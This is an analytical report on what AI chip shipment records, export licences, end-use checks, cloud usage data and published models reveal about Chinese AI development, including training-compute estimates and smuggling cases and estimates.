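# What Chip Sales and Cloud Access Reveal About AI Development Abroad

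## What an outside observer wants to know, and the four places to look

Governments, chiefly that of the United States, monitor foreign AI development to learn what AI other countries, chiefly China, are building and what it can do. Private companies do most of the building and keep much of it secret, and a foreign government has no general right to inspect their work. Officials and outside researchers therefore rely on four sources: records of AI chip shipments, US officials' visits to buyers abroad, records of how customers use rented chips, and the models and papers that foreign developers publish. An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend.

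One argument for selling or renting chips to a rival is that doing so also reveals information about the rival's AI. Whether it does depends on what the four sources contain, who holds them, and how easily a developer can keep a project out of them.

### From chips to use

The observer would most like to know whether a foreign model has dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and who is using them. The observer can't learn either when a chip is sold, because several steps come between the sale and the model's use.

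A company buys chips, mounts them in servers and links thousands of them in a data centre. There it carries out a training run, the long computation that produces a model. During the run, software processes an enormous amount of text and other data and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The finished model is a file, and even its developer discovers some of its capabilities only by testing. Running the model for users, which engineers call inference, also occupies chips.

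Knowing about one step gives only partial knowledge of the next. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload, so a building full of AI chips may be doing very little training. The size of a training run is only a rough guide to what the model can do. And a model that can find flaws in software may help either criminals or the people who fix those flaws.

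Each of the four sources bears on a different part of this chain.

| Source | What it covers | Who holds the record | How a government gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip shipment records | Chips | Chip companies, server makers, distributors, exporters; BIS for licences | Licence applications, export filings, requests to companies |
| End-use checks | The data centre | BIS | Its own officials make the record |
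| Records of cloud use | The training run, and some inference | The cloud operator | Reporting rules, licence conditions, investigations |
| Published models and papers | The finished model and its capabilities | Anyone who downloads them | The same way as everyone else |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. In an end-use check, US officials visit a buyer abroad, before or after shipment, to confirm who has the goods and for what purpose.

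The middle columns matter because governments do not yet know about a record in a company's files. Chips often pass through several companies. In an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes a route from the chip's designer through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller to the final user. Each seller knows its own customer but may know nothing about the customer's customer. BIS pieces the route together from trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and end-use checks.

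The Megaspeed case shows the delay this can involve. Megaspeed is a Singaporean company that supplies computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. US officials are investigating it over possible diversion, the movement of an exported chip to a place or user not named in its licence or paperwork. According to the Department of Justice's joint statement with Commerce (2026), Commerce opened its investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and its agents visited the company that June. So investigators worked for at least four months, and possibly more than a year, before requesting sales records that Nvidia already had, though they may have had export filings or intelligence by then.

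Governments have even less direct access to cloud records. A customer with remote access uses chips over a network without holding them, as when it rents from a cloud company. The operator collects usage telemetry, the technical and billing data on how its machines are used. It commonly charges by the chip-hour, so it knows how much computing each customer bought, but it may not know what the customer computed. Sastry and colleagues point out that a chip handles only a stream of very low-level instructions, from which it is hard to tell what the work is for.

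Published models are the exception, because anyone can examine them without a licence, treaty or subpoena. Many Chinese developers release open weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download the model, run it and test it. But the developer decides what to release and when, and a government learns nothing this way about a model that stays private.

### Why observers start with chips

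Developing a model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, meaning the amount of calculation available or used. Anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset at almost no cost, and nobody has a good measure of talent. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects that customs officers can count. A chip that one developer is using is not available to another.

Sastry and colleagues base their case for monitoring compute on four properties: it is detectable, excludable, and quantifiable, and its supply chain is very concentrated. Excludable means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Concentration helps because a handful of firms design the leading chips and the tools for making them, so there are few places to watch. To illustrate detectability, they give the power draw of an eight-chip H100 server as 10.2 kilowatts. At that rate, a cluster of 20,000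 H100s needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking, which is roughly the demand of a small town.

Compute also affects what a model can do. Researchers have found that a model's accuracy at its training task improves smoothly as its size, data and compute grow, in patterns known as scaling laws. Developers have acted on this, and the compute used to train notable models has doubled about every six months since 2010. Chips became cheaper far more slowly, so most of the growth came from buying more of them.

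Compute is an imperfect guide to AI capability. Algorithms improve each year, so a compute threshold that identifies a powerful model today will miss one later. Narrow models can also be dangerous at a small fraction of the compute. For this reason, the US executive order of October 2023 on AI, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations for general models and at 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Chip counts are therefore decent evidence about who can compete at the leading edge of general-purpose AI, but poor evidence about a small laboratory working on pathogens. Finding a data centre also doesn't show what it is used for, because most large ones hold general-purpose computers and satellite images cannot distinguish a training run from payroll processing.

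### From a chip count to a training run

Researchers measure a training run by its total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers. The research organisation Epoch AI, which publishes estimates for hundreds of models, sets out two methods in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. An analyst can count the operations implied by the model's design and the quantity of its training data, which requires the developer to disclose both. Or the analyst can work from the hardware:

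training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's specifications. For the H100 it is 989.4 trillion FLOP per second (about 10<sup>15</sup>) on 16-bit numbers, the figure that *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses. The same chip runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers.

No training run reaches the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI estimates that large runs typically reach 30–50% of it. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 38–43% on H100s, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026).

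Suppose a developer runs 20,000 H100s for 90 days at 35% of peak. At full speed the cluster would perform 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second, so at 35% it performs 7 × 10<sup>18</sup>. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, that comes to 5.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, roughly half the 2023 order's threshold for general models. The same cluster would need about 165 days to reach the threshold.

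The arithmetic is easy, but an outsider seldom knows all the inputs. A shipment record can supply the number of chips, and the type of chip gives the peak speed. The developer knows the other two inputs, the share of peak and the time, and a cloud operator knows them in part if the developer rents. Errors in the four inputs multiply. If an observer knows only that the cluster has between 15,000 and 25,000 H100s, that the run took between 60 and 120 days, and that the share of peak was somewhere in Epoch AI's range, the estimate can be anywhere from 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The low end is under a quarter of the 2023 line and the high end is over it. With only the chip count, the formula gives a capacity, about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP a day in this example, and does not show that any training took place.

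Real stocks of chips are also mixed, so analysts convert them to H100 equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. Nvidia's older A100 has a peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second, so 10,000 A100s equal about 3,200 H100s. The conversion leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, which both affect how much of the peak a developer can reach.

### What US controls have done since October 2022

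American law partly determines the mix of chips in China. Before 2022 the United States mostly restricted sales to particular Chinese firms, such as Huawei. On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted sales of advanced chips to the whole country, along with the equipment and software for making them.

BIS judges how advanced a chip is by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. TPP can be added up over a whole data centre. An H100 scores about 15,800 and an A100 just under 5,000. The 2022 rules covered chips that reached both 4,800 TPP and 600 gigabytes per second on their links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the computing power but had slower links. BIS closed that gap in October 2023. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts that BIS dropped the link-speed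 test, brought chips from 1,600 TPP upward into scope, and added a measure of performance per unit of chip area. BIS also extended the controls to 43 more countries to hinder diversion through them. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, which had much less computing power but fast memory. In 2024 BIS restricted that kind of memory too.

Policy has changed several times since then. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put most of the world under a tiered licensing system. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Trump administration also required a licence for the H20, then in August approved sales on terms that gave the government 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export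 Controls and China* (2025) covers this history. Since January 2026 BIS has considered exports of the stronger H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

Chinese companies can also buy chips through subsidiaries elsewhere. BIS had required licences for such sales since November 2023, but Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the unenforced Diffusion Rule had left traders unsure whether the requirement still applied. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did (Quartz, 2026). In November 2026 the agency added a rule on remote access through data centres in third countries. The announcement (BIS, 2026) refers to "super intelligence (SI)" chips. SI is now the US government's term for AI and does not imply a model beyond human ability. The most advanced American chips remain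 barred from sale to China.

Besides limiting supply, the controls produce information. An exporter who needs a licence has to tell BIS about the buyer. The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) also requires applicants to list remote users who are in China, or whose parent company is based there, and to have an independent American laboratory confirm the chips' specifications. Chips below the threshold may not need a licence, so BIS may receive no application for them, and Huawei chips made and sold inside China leave no American record.

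### The four questions

The same four questions apply to shipment records, end-use checks, cloud records and published models.

A sales ledger lists the buyer's name, a quantity and a date, and an end-use check gives a count of machines at one address on one day, but neither shows whether the chips are used for training.

A record may be open to a company, a foreign government, BIS or everyone, and access may change only after an investigator asks.

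Questions about a firm's training runs and its models' dangerous capabilities need separate answers. Good evidence that a firm could complete a run of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is weak evidence that its model can help someone write malicious code. Testing the published model can give good evidence about that capability, but little about the firm's chips.

Developers can hide some activities more easily than others. Hiding a chip purchase takes willing middlemen and false paperwork, and exposes the people involved to prosecution. Renting cloud computing through another company may take only a contract. A developer can hide a finished model by not publishing it.

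## What chip shipment records show

An AI server usually changes hands several times before anyone switches it on, and each sale and border crossing leaves a record. For example, suppose a data centre company near Kuala Lumpur wants a server with eight H200s, which are Nvidia chips with the same computing power as the H100 but faster memory.

### The path of one server

Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies, chiefly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), to make them. Its orders to TSMC don't identify the chips' final user. Manufacturing records matter more when the designer is obscure, because an unknown firm may be ordering chips for a company that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has barred. The BIS rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore requires chip makers to vet new customers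 and report on the riskier ones.

The finished chips go to a server manufacturer, often in Taiwan as well. Nvidia's part in the sale ends when it invoices that company. Nvidia calls such buyers direct customers, a group that also includes distributors and system integrators. The cloud companies, internet firms and public bodies that use the chips are mostly indirect customers, who buy from the direct ones. In fiscal 2025, which ended on 26 January 2025, three direct customers accounted for 34% of Nvidia's revenue. The company's annual report lists them only as A, B and C.

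Suppose the server manufacturer sells the machine to a distributor in Singapore, which sells it to a Malaysian reseller, which sells it to the data centre company. Each of these three sales adds an invoice, and only the buyer and seller hold copies. The machine may fly directly from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering Singapore. Taiwanese customs receives an export declaration and Malaysian customs receives an import entry, but the United States has no automatic right to read either. Published trade statistics combine such entries into broad product categories, so outsiders can't identify the individual server.

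US customs records cover chips only if they cross the US border. A company exporting from the United States reports the goods, their value and the recipient through the government's Automated Export System. A shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia isn't reported there, though US export rules still apply to the chips because they depend on American technology. If those rules require a licence, the application goes to BIS whatever route the goods take.

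Few records show what happens to the server after it arrives. If the data centre company sells it to a neighbour, the server crosses no border, so nobody fills in a customs form. US rules can also require a licence for a resale within a foreign country, but BIS learns of the sale only if the seller applies for one or someone reports it. Smugglers can therefore get the server through a single unreported resale.

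### What Nvidia's accounts count

Researchers without access to invoices often turn to company accounts, which are public and audited. However, these accounts show the value of sales rather than the number of chips, and the company has to choose which country to list each sale under.

Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2025, filed on 26 February 2025, attributes $23.7 billion, or 18% of the company's revenue, to Singapore. Shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of revenue, or under $2.6 billion. The report sorts sales by the customer's billing address, and a footnote explains that customers "use Singapore to centralize invoicing" while the goods almost always go elsewhere. At least $21 billion of the Singapore total was therefore for goods sent to other countries, which the report doesn't identify. The Singapore total was $2.3 billion two years earlier, but the shipping figure shows that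 its tenfold rise did not reflect a similar build-up of chips in Singapore.

The gap by itself is not evidence of smuggling, because multinational companies commonly buy through one regional office. A cloud company, for example, might pay in Singapore for servers that go to Japan. But a diverted shipment billed in Singapore would look the same in these accounts as an ordinary one.

Nvidia has since changed its method. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note in the annual report it filed on 25 February 2026, sorts revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters and restates earlier years to match. Singapore no longer has a line of its own. The two methods give quite different pictures of the same sales:

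| Nvidia revenue, fiscal 2025 (billions of dollars) | By billing address | By headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | no separate line |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 |
| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 |
| Total | 130.5 | 130.5 |

China's share grows by almost half when sales are counted by the customer's headquarters instead of billing address. Companies with headquarters in China must therefore have paid for at least $7.9 billion of Nvidia's products through addresses outside the country. Customers with headquarters in Singapore now fall under "Other", which totals $4.4 billion, so at least $19.3 billion of the Singapore billing came from American, Taiwanese and Chinese companies. The accounts don't show how much came from each group.

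Headquarters location is the better measure for tracking Chinese AI, since a Chinese company's purchases count as Chinese wherever it pays for them. It still misses anything the company buys through someone else. Such indirect buying is clearest in Taiwan, where server manufacturers buy chips for customers around the world. Customers based there accounted for $42.3 billion of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026. Nvidia estimates that 76% of the data centre part of that revenue was for end customers in the United States and Europe. The rest, which could be as much as $10 billion, was for end customers elsewhere. Nvidia has to estimate this split, which suggests that a chip designer can tell little from its own invoices about sales further down the chain.

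Estimating chip counts from revenue adds another error. Nvidia doesn't publish the number of chips it sells in each country, and its China revenue includes gaming cards and networking equipment. Across the whole company, data centre products made up 88% of revenue in fiscal 2025, and about a ninth of that came from networking, but the accounts don't give this split for China. The count also depends on the price per chip. A billion dollars buys 100,000 chips at $10,000 each, but only 40,000 at $25,000. From the accounts alone, an analyst can estimate how much Chinese companies spend with Nvidia and whether the sum is rising, but can't get a chip count accurate enough for a training-compute formula.

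### What a licence adds

A licence application gives BIS the product, quantity, seller and intended user in one file. BIS estimates that the standard application form takes about half an hour to complete, compared with three minutes for an ordinary export filing.

The conditions for selling H200-class chips to China are the fullest example. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, including the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Exporters must meet a list of conditions to get case-by-case review.

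One condition caps the combined computing power of the units sent to China and Macau at 50% of the total for units received by American customers, counted from the product's first commercial shipment. The exporter must tell BIS how many units American customers have received. If they had received a million H200s, the ceiling for China and Macau would be 500,000. BIS can therefore calculate the most units of each product that Nvidia could legally have sent, without relying on revenue figures.

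Before export, a laboratory tests the chips' computing power, memory and link speed. It may test a sample it chooses from each batch and can't have a financial stake in the sale. The tests give BIS good evidence of the chips' peak speed, one of the four inputs to an estimate of training compute, but no evidence of where the chips go afterwards.

The tests must take place in the US, but Nvidia's supply chain is mostly in Asia. Chips for China therefore have to enter the United States and leave again, which creates an American import entry and export filing that a direct shipment from Taiwan would not. According to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, a chapter of Nvidia's February 2026 annual report, this route also exposes the chips to a 25% tariff on entry.

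The remaining conditions concern the buyer. The exporter must describe the site's physical security and explain how the buyer screens its customers to keep military, intelligence and other barred users from getting remote access. The exporter must also supply a list of expected remote users, which comes from the buyer or another party to the deal. BIS therefore starts from the buyer's own account of its plans, given before the chips arrive. The agency says it will routinely check the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

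The conditions don't require anyone to describe a model or a training run. The exporter certifies that the chips won't be used for certain purposes, such as military use or work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The rule comes closest to covering models when the buyer rents out computing power, because the exporter must then verify that the buyer and its tenants won't pass weights trained on the chips to users whom the licence doesn't name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a tenant from publishing an open-weight model trained on licensed H200s. BIS may not have meant that, but if it enforced the clause strictly, American researchers would lose access to models that they can now download and test.

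Until 19 November 2026, selling the server to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent generally required no licence, but the seller had to check whether the buyer had a Chinese parent. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised exporters in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* to identify a buyer's owners and headquarters before shipping. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal.

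Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt from the licence requirement if the sale is reported. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Morrison Foerster, whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must report it. The licence requirement also covers sales within the five countries, including domestic resales. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already required reports and supporting records for some exports made without an individual licence. If sellers comply, BIS will receive an application or a report for each such sale in a region where it previously had to piece together many sales afterwards.

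### Approved sales and delivered chips

Chip sales can fall far short of what export licences allow. The August 2025 licences for Nvidia's weaker H20 chip had produced about $60 million in sales by the company's February 2026 report, roughly 0.3% of the $19.7 billion that Chinese customers paid Nvidia in the fiscal year the report covered. Much of the rest presumably came from products that needed no licence, such as gaming cards and H20s sold before the US government began requiring one in April 2025.

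H200 sales to China have been even slower. On 24 February 2026 David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told a House committee that Nvidia had yet to sell one there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). A day later Nvidia disclosed that it had a licence to export small amounts to specific Chinese customers. It had earned nothing from the licence and didn't know whether China would let the chips in. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026) reported that the company had left Chinese data centre sales out of its forecast for the next quarter.

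By mid-May the US had approved much larger sales. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*, citing a Reuters report of 14 May, reported about ten approved buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips, for a maximum of about 750,000. Nvidia had delivered none, because the Chinese government had told its technology companies to wait.

An analyst who added up the licences that month would have counted three quarters of a million chips that Chinese companies didn't have. The licences did show which firms BIS was willing to let buy chips and the maximum for each. To learn whether the chips had moved, the analyst needed evidence of delivery, such as an export filing or revenue in Nvidia's accounts.

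### The largest run a stock of chips allows

If deliveries go ahead and a company receives 100,000 H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s, the chips could together perform 9.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second. Running at peak speed for 90 days, they would perform 7.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. At a more realistic 35% of peak, the total is 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and Epoch AI's range of 30–50% gives 2.3 to 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup>. All of these totals exceed the 2023 executive order's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> for general models. At 35% of peak, a company with the 75,000 chips of a single licence could reach that threshold in about 45 days.

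These figures are upper limits that depend on certain assumptions. The limits would be higher if the company also owns older chips, Huawei chips or smuggled ones, or rents more abroad. A run of 180 days would double them. But if the company has spread its H200s over several sites with slow links between them, it couldn't easily use them all for one run.

Even so, a ceiling can expose contradictions. If records show that a company has 10,000 H200s, it can perform at most 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days at 50% of peak. Suppose the company then releases a model whose size and training data suggest that training took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Either the run lasted nearly eight months, the company used chips that the records don't show, or the estimate for the model is wrong, and an investigator can look into each possibility.

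An analyst can't conclude from the same arithmetic that a large run took place. A developer could use all 100,000 chips to train one model, split them among ten models of 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP each, or train nothing and use them to answer users' questions. JD.com, one of the approved buyers, is an online retailer and might use H200s mainly to decide which products to show each shopper. The invoice, the export filing and the laboratory's certificate would be identical in every case. Knowing the buyer's business helps an analyst guess, but that knowledge comes from outside the shipment record, and a retailer can also train a language model.

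BIS's November rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that retailers and social media companies use to choose what customers see, from the new licence requirement for data centres with Chinese customers. Whether a data centre qualifies for the exemption depends on what its chips are used for, which delivery papers don't record.

A ceiling on computing power is least useful for judging danger. At 35% of peak, 100 H200s would take about 33 days to reach 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the lower threshold that the 2023 executive order set for biological models. A purchase of thirteen eight-chip servers would supply enough chips and would hardly stand out in any of these records. The buyer with 100,000 chips could do the same work in under an hour.

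## Chips missing from the records

A ceiling on a company's computing power holds only if the records list every chip the company has. Chinese developers also have access to smuggled chips, to chips that their foreign subsidiaries bought without a licence, and to chips made in China. Smuggled chips are the hardest of these to count, and the strongest evidence about them comes from criminal cases.

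### What prosecutors have found

The largest case concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, an American manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged one of its co-founders, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the men directed a company in Southeast Asia to order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. The company had the servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. At least $510 million of them went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. False documents named the Southeast Asian company as the final user, and the defendants set up thousands of dummy servers for inspectors to count. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

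These servers left records, but an analyst who added up Nvidia's sales to China would have missed all of them. Super Micro has its headquarters in California, so Nvidia's current accounts would list chips sold to it as American revenue. Many of the servers went from the United States to Taiwan before delivery in Southeast Asia.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth man, Shuwei Shao, to the case, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They allege that Shao, a Chinese citizen, used his own companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed, the Singaporean company already under investigation, and for customers in China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that one of those companies develops components for Chinese missile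 and radar systems.

Smaller cases follow much the same pattern. A Houston businessman and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, using paperwork that misdescribed the goods and the recipients. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that more than $50 million of the money came from China. In Florida, prosecutors charged four people with sending 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The buyer on paper was Janford Realtor, which had never handled any real estate. Agents stopped two later shipments. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) reports $3.89 million in payments from China.

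In August 2025, the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals in Los Angeles over tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with China, says their company sent at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia. Firms in Hong Kong and China, rather than the users named on the paperwork, paid for them. In several of these cases, the bank transfers could be traced to China, but the shipping papers listed other destinations. BIS routinely sees shipping papers but generally sees bank transfers only after an investigation has begun.

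Sellers sometimes catch false buyers themselves. In October 2023 a man claiming to act for a Thai company ordered 750 servers for about $170 million. The seller noticed that someone the man wanted to add to the emails worked for a company in China, and the chip's designer then could not verify the Thai user. The sale fell through, as did another attempt in 2024. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes both attempts.

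Court cases probably give a lopsided sample of chip diversion. They mostly involve an American company, warehouse or assembly line, where US agents can search and make arrests. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia to China may involve none of these. Jacob Feldgoise, the Georgetown researcher, told Tavenner that American law enforcement has more trouble detecting diversion because most of the chips are made abroad.

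### The CNAS estimate for 2024

Researchers who estimate the total number of smuggled chips have to guess at the undetected cases. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, attempted this for 2024. It drew on reports by six news outlets, including one of a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. CNAS researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for chips under export control. Sellers who gave their stock averaged about 1,200 chips per listing for servers and 400 for separate cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers may exaggerate their stock, and two sellers may advertise the same chips.

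The researchers then modelled two routes into China. In the first, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and send them on. In the second, a working cloud company acts as a front, buying large lots from server makers or chip companies and re-exporting part of them. The researchers had only plausible ranges for inputs such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders, so they used a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer repeatedly picked a random value from each range and calculated the total, which produced a distribution of possible totals.

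CNAS's median estimate was that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about 10% of the training capacity that China acquired that year, but the model's estimates ranged from 1% to 40%. Because the range was so wide, CNAS could show that smuggling was probably significant, but not whether it changed what Chinese developers could train.

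### Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. It uses two separate methods to reach this estimate.

One method starts with chips reported to have left the legitimate supply chain. Chips described in indictments and press investigations up to April 2026 add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents, including about 141,000 from the Super Micro case and about 111,000 from the Megaspeed case. The Megaspeed figure is based on the gap between the company's imports and Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but the inventory found servers holding only about 86,000. The other 50,000 may be in China, or the inventory may have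 missed some of them.

Epoch AI allows for these doubts. It assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips, reached China. The midpoints of these ranges reduce the known cases to about 190,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI also assumes that reports of smuggling are about 80% accurate overall, which leaves roughly 150,000, and that journalists and investigators have discovered about a quarter of all diversion, which brings the total to about 600,000. Its simulation, which draws from the full ranges instead of using midpoints, gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

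The other method estimates sales inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers have talked to reporters. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Seventy-five dealers selling 1,600 chips each, near the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic scale, would sell 120,000 in total. A few very large dealers could raise the total substantially. Epoch AI also adds chips for buyers who arrange their own imports, since it thinks dealers handle about 82% of the trade. For 2024 and 2025 together, this method gives a median of 700,000 chips and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

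Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging their random draws, with more weight on the diversion cases. The averaging partly explains why the final range is narrower than either original range. This narrowing is justified only if the two methods' errors are unrelated. Both methods use several of the same press cases, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

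The known cases may count some chips twice. Epoch AI treated Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate channels because reports suggested that Megaspeed bought from Nvidia and a different server maker. But in the December indictment, prosecutors say that some of the Super Micro servers were for Megaspeed and its customers. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were already in the Super Micro total, the known cases would fall from 282,000 H100 equivalents to 171,000. A complete overlap seems unlikely, but even a partial one would lower the starting figure.

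Published figures can also seem to conflict because they use different units. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 is in H100 equivalents, while Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's count of physical chips for those two years is similar, at 466,000. Many of them are B200s, a newer Nvidia model, and each B200 counts as more than one H100.

The estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Epoch AI's dealer model closely follows CNAS's approach. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100 equivalents for the two years, but started from the CNAS figure for 2024.

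### If half is hidden, or nine tenths

Feldgoise compares chip smuggling to an iceberg and says it matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% of it lies below the surface. The calculation takes one line:

total smuggled = known amount ÷ (1 − undetected share)

The table applies it to Epoch AI's 282,000 known H100 equivalents and to the 150,000 that remain after allowing for false reports and chips that never arrived.

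| Share undetected | Total if all 282,000 reached China | Total if 150,000 did |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 353,000 | 188,000 |
| 50% | 564,000 | 300,000 |
| 75% | 1.13 million | 600,000 |
| 90% | 2.82 million | 1.5 million |

Raising the hidden share from 50% to 90% multiplies the total by five. The formula becomes more sensitive as the hidden share grows, so going from 90% to 95% would double the total again. The right-hand column nearly reproduces the range of Epoch AI's diversion method, which suggests that most of that range comes from the detection rate.

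Nobody has measured the detection rate. Epoch AI estimates a median of about 25%, with a range of 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a footnote. It based the estimate partly on figures for other crimes, using 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Epoch AI argues that smuggling should be easier to detect than many illegal trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes their earlier shipments. That seems right for a scheme like the Super Micro one, which ran for many months through the same company, but less convincing for dealers who sell a few dozen chips a month.

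Detection also takes time. The servers in the Super Micro case moved in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors made the Megaspeed connection public only in December 2026. Any count of known cases will therefore understate the most recent smuggling.

These estimates allow a rough correction to the shipment figures. Epoch AI says the known cases equal about a quarter of the computing power that China imported legally or made itself, which puts the lawful stock at about 1.2 million H100 equivalents. Smuggling would add 24% to that stock at the low end of Epoch AI's range, 55% at the median and 133% at the high end. An analyst who counted only lawful sources could miss from a fifth to more than half of China's AI computing power.

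The correction works for the country but not for a particular developer, since the estimates don't show who has the smuggled chips. Megaspeed's missing chips alone could perform about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days at 35% of peak, three times the 2023 executive order's threshold for general models. If one company in China has them all, it could do far larger training runs than its purchase records suggest, but if fifty companies share them evenly, none could come near that threshold with them in 90 days.

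### Nvidia's account of its own chips

For much of this period, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied that AI chips were being diverted. In May 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tonnes. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) quotes that remark alongside his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026: "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang still maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls.

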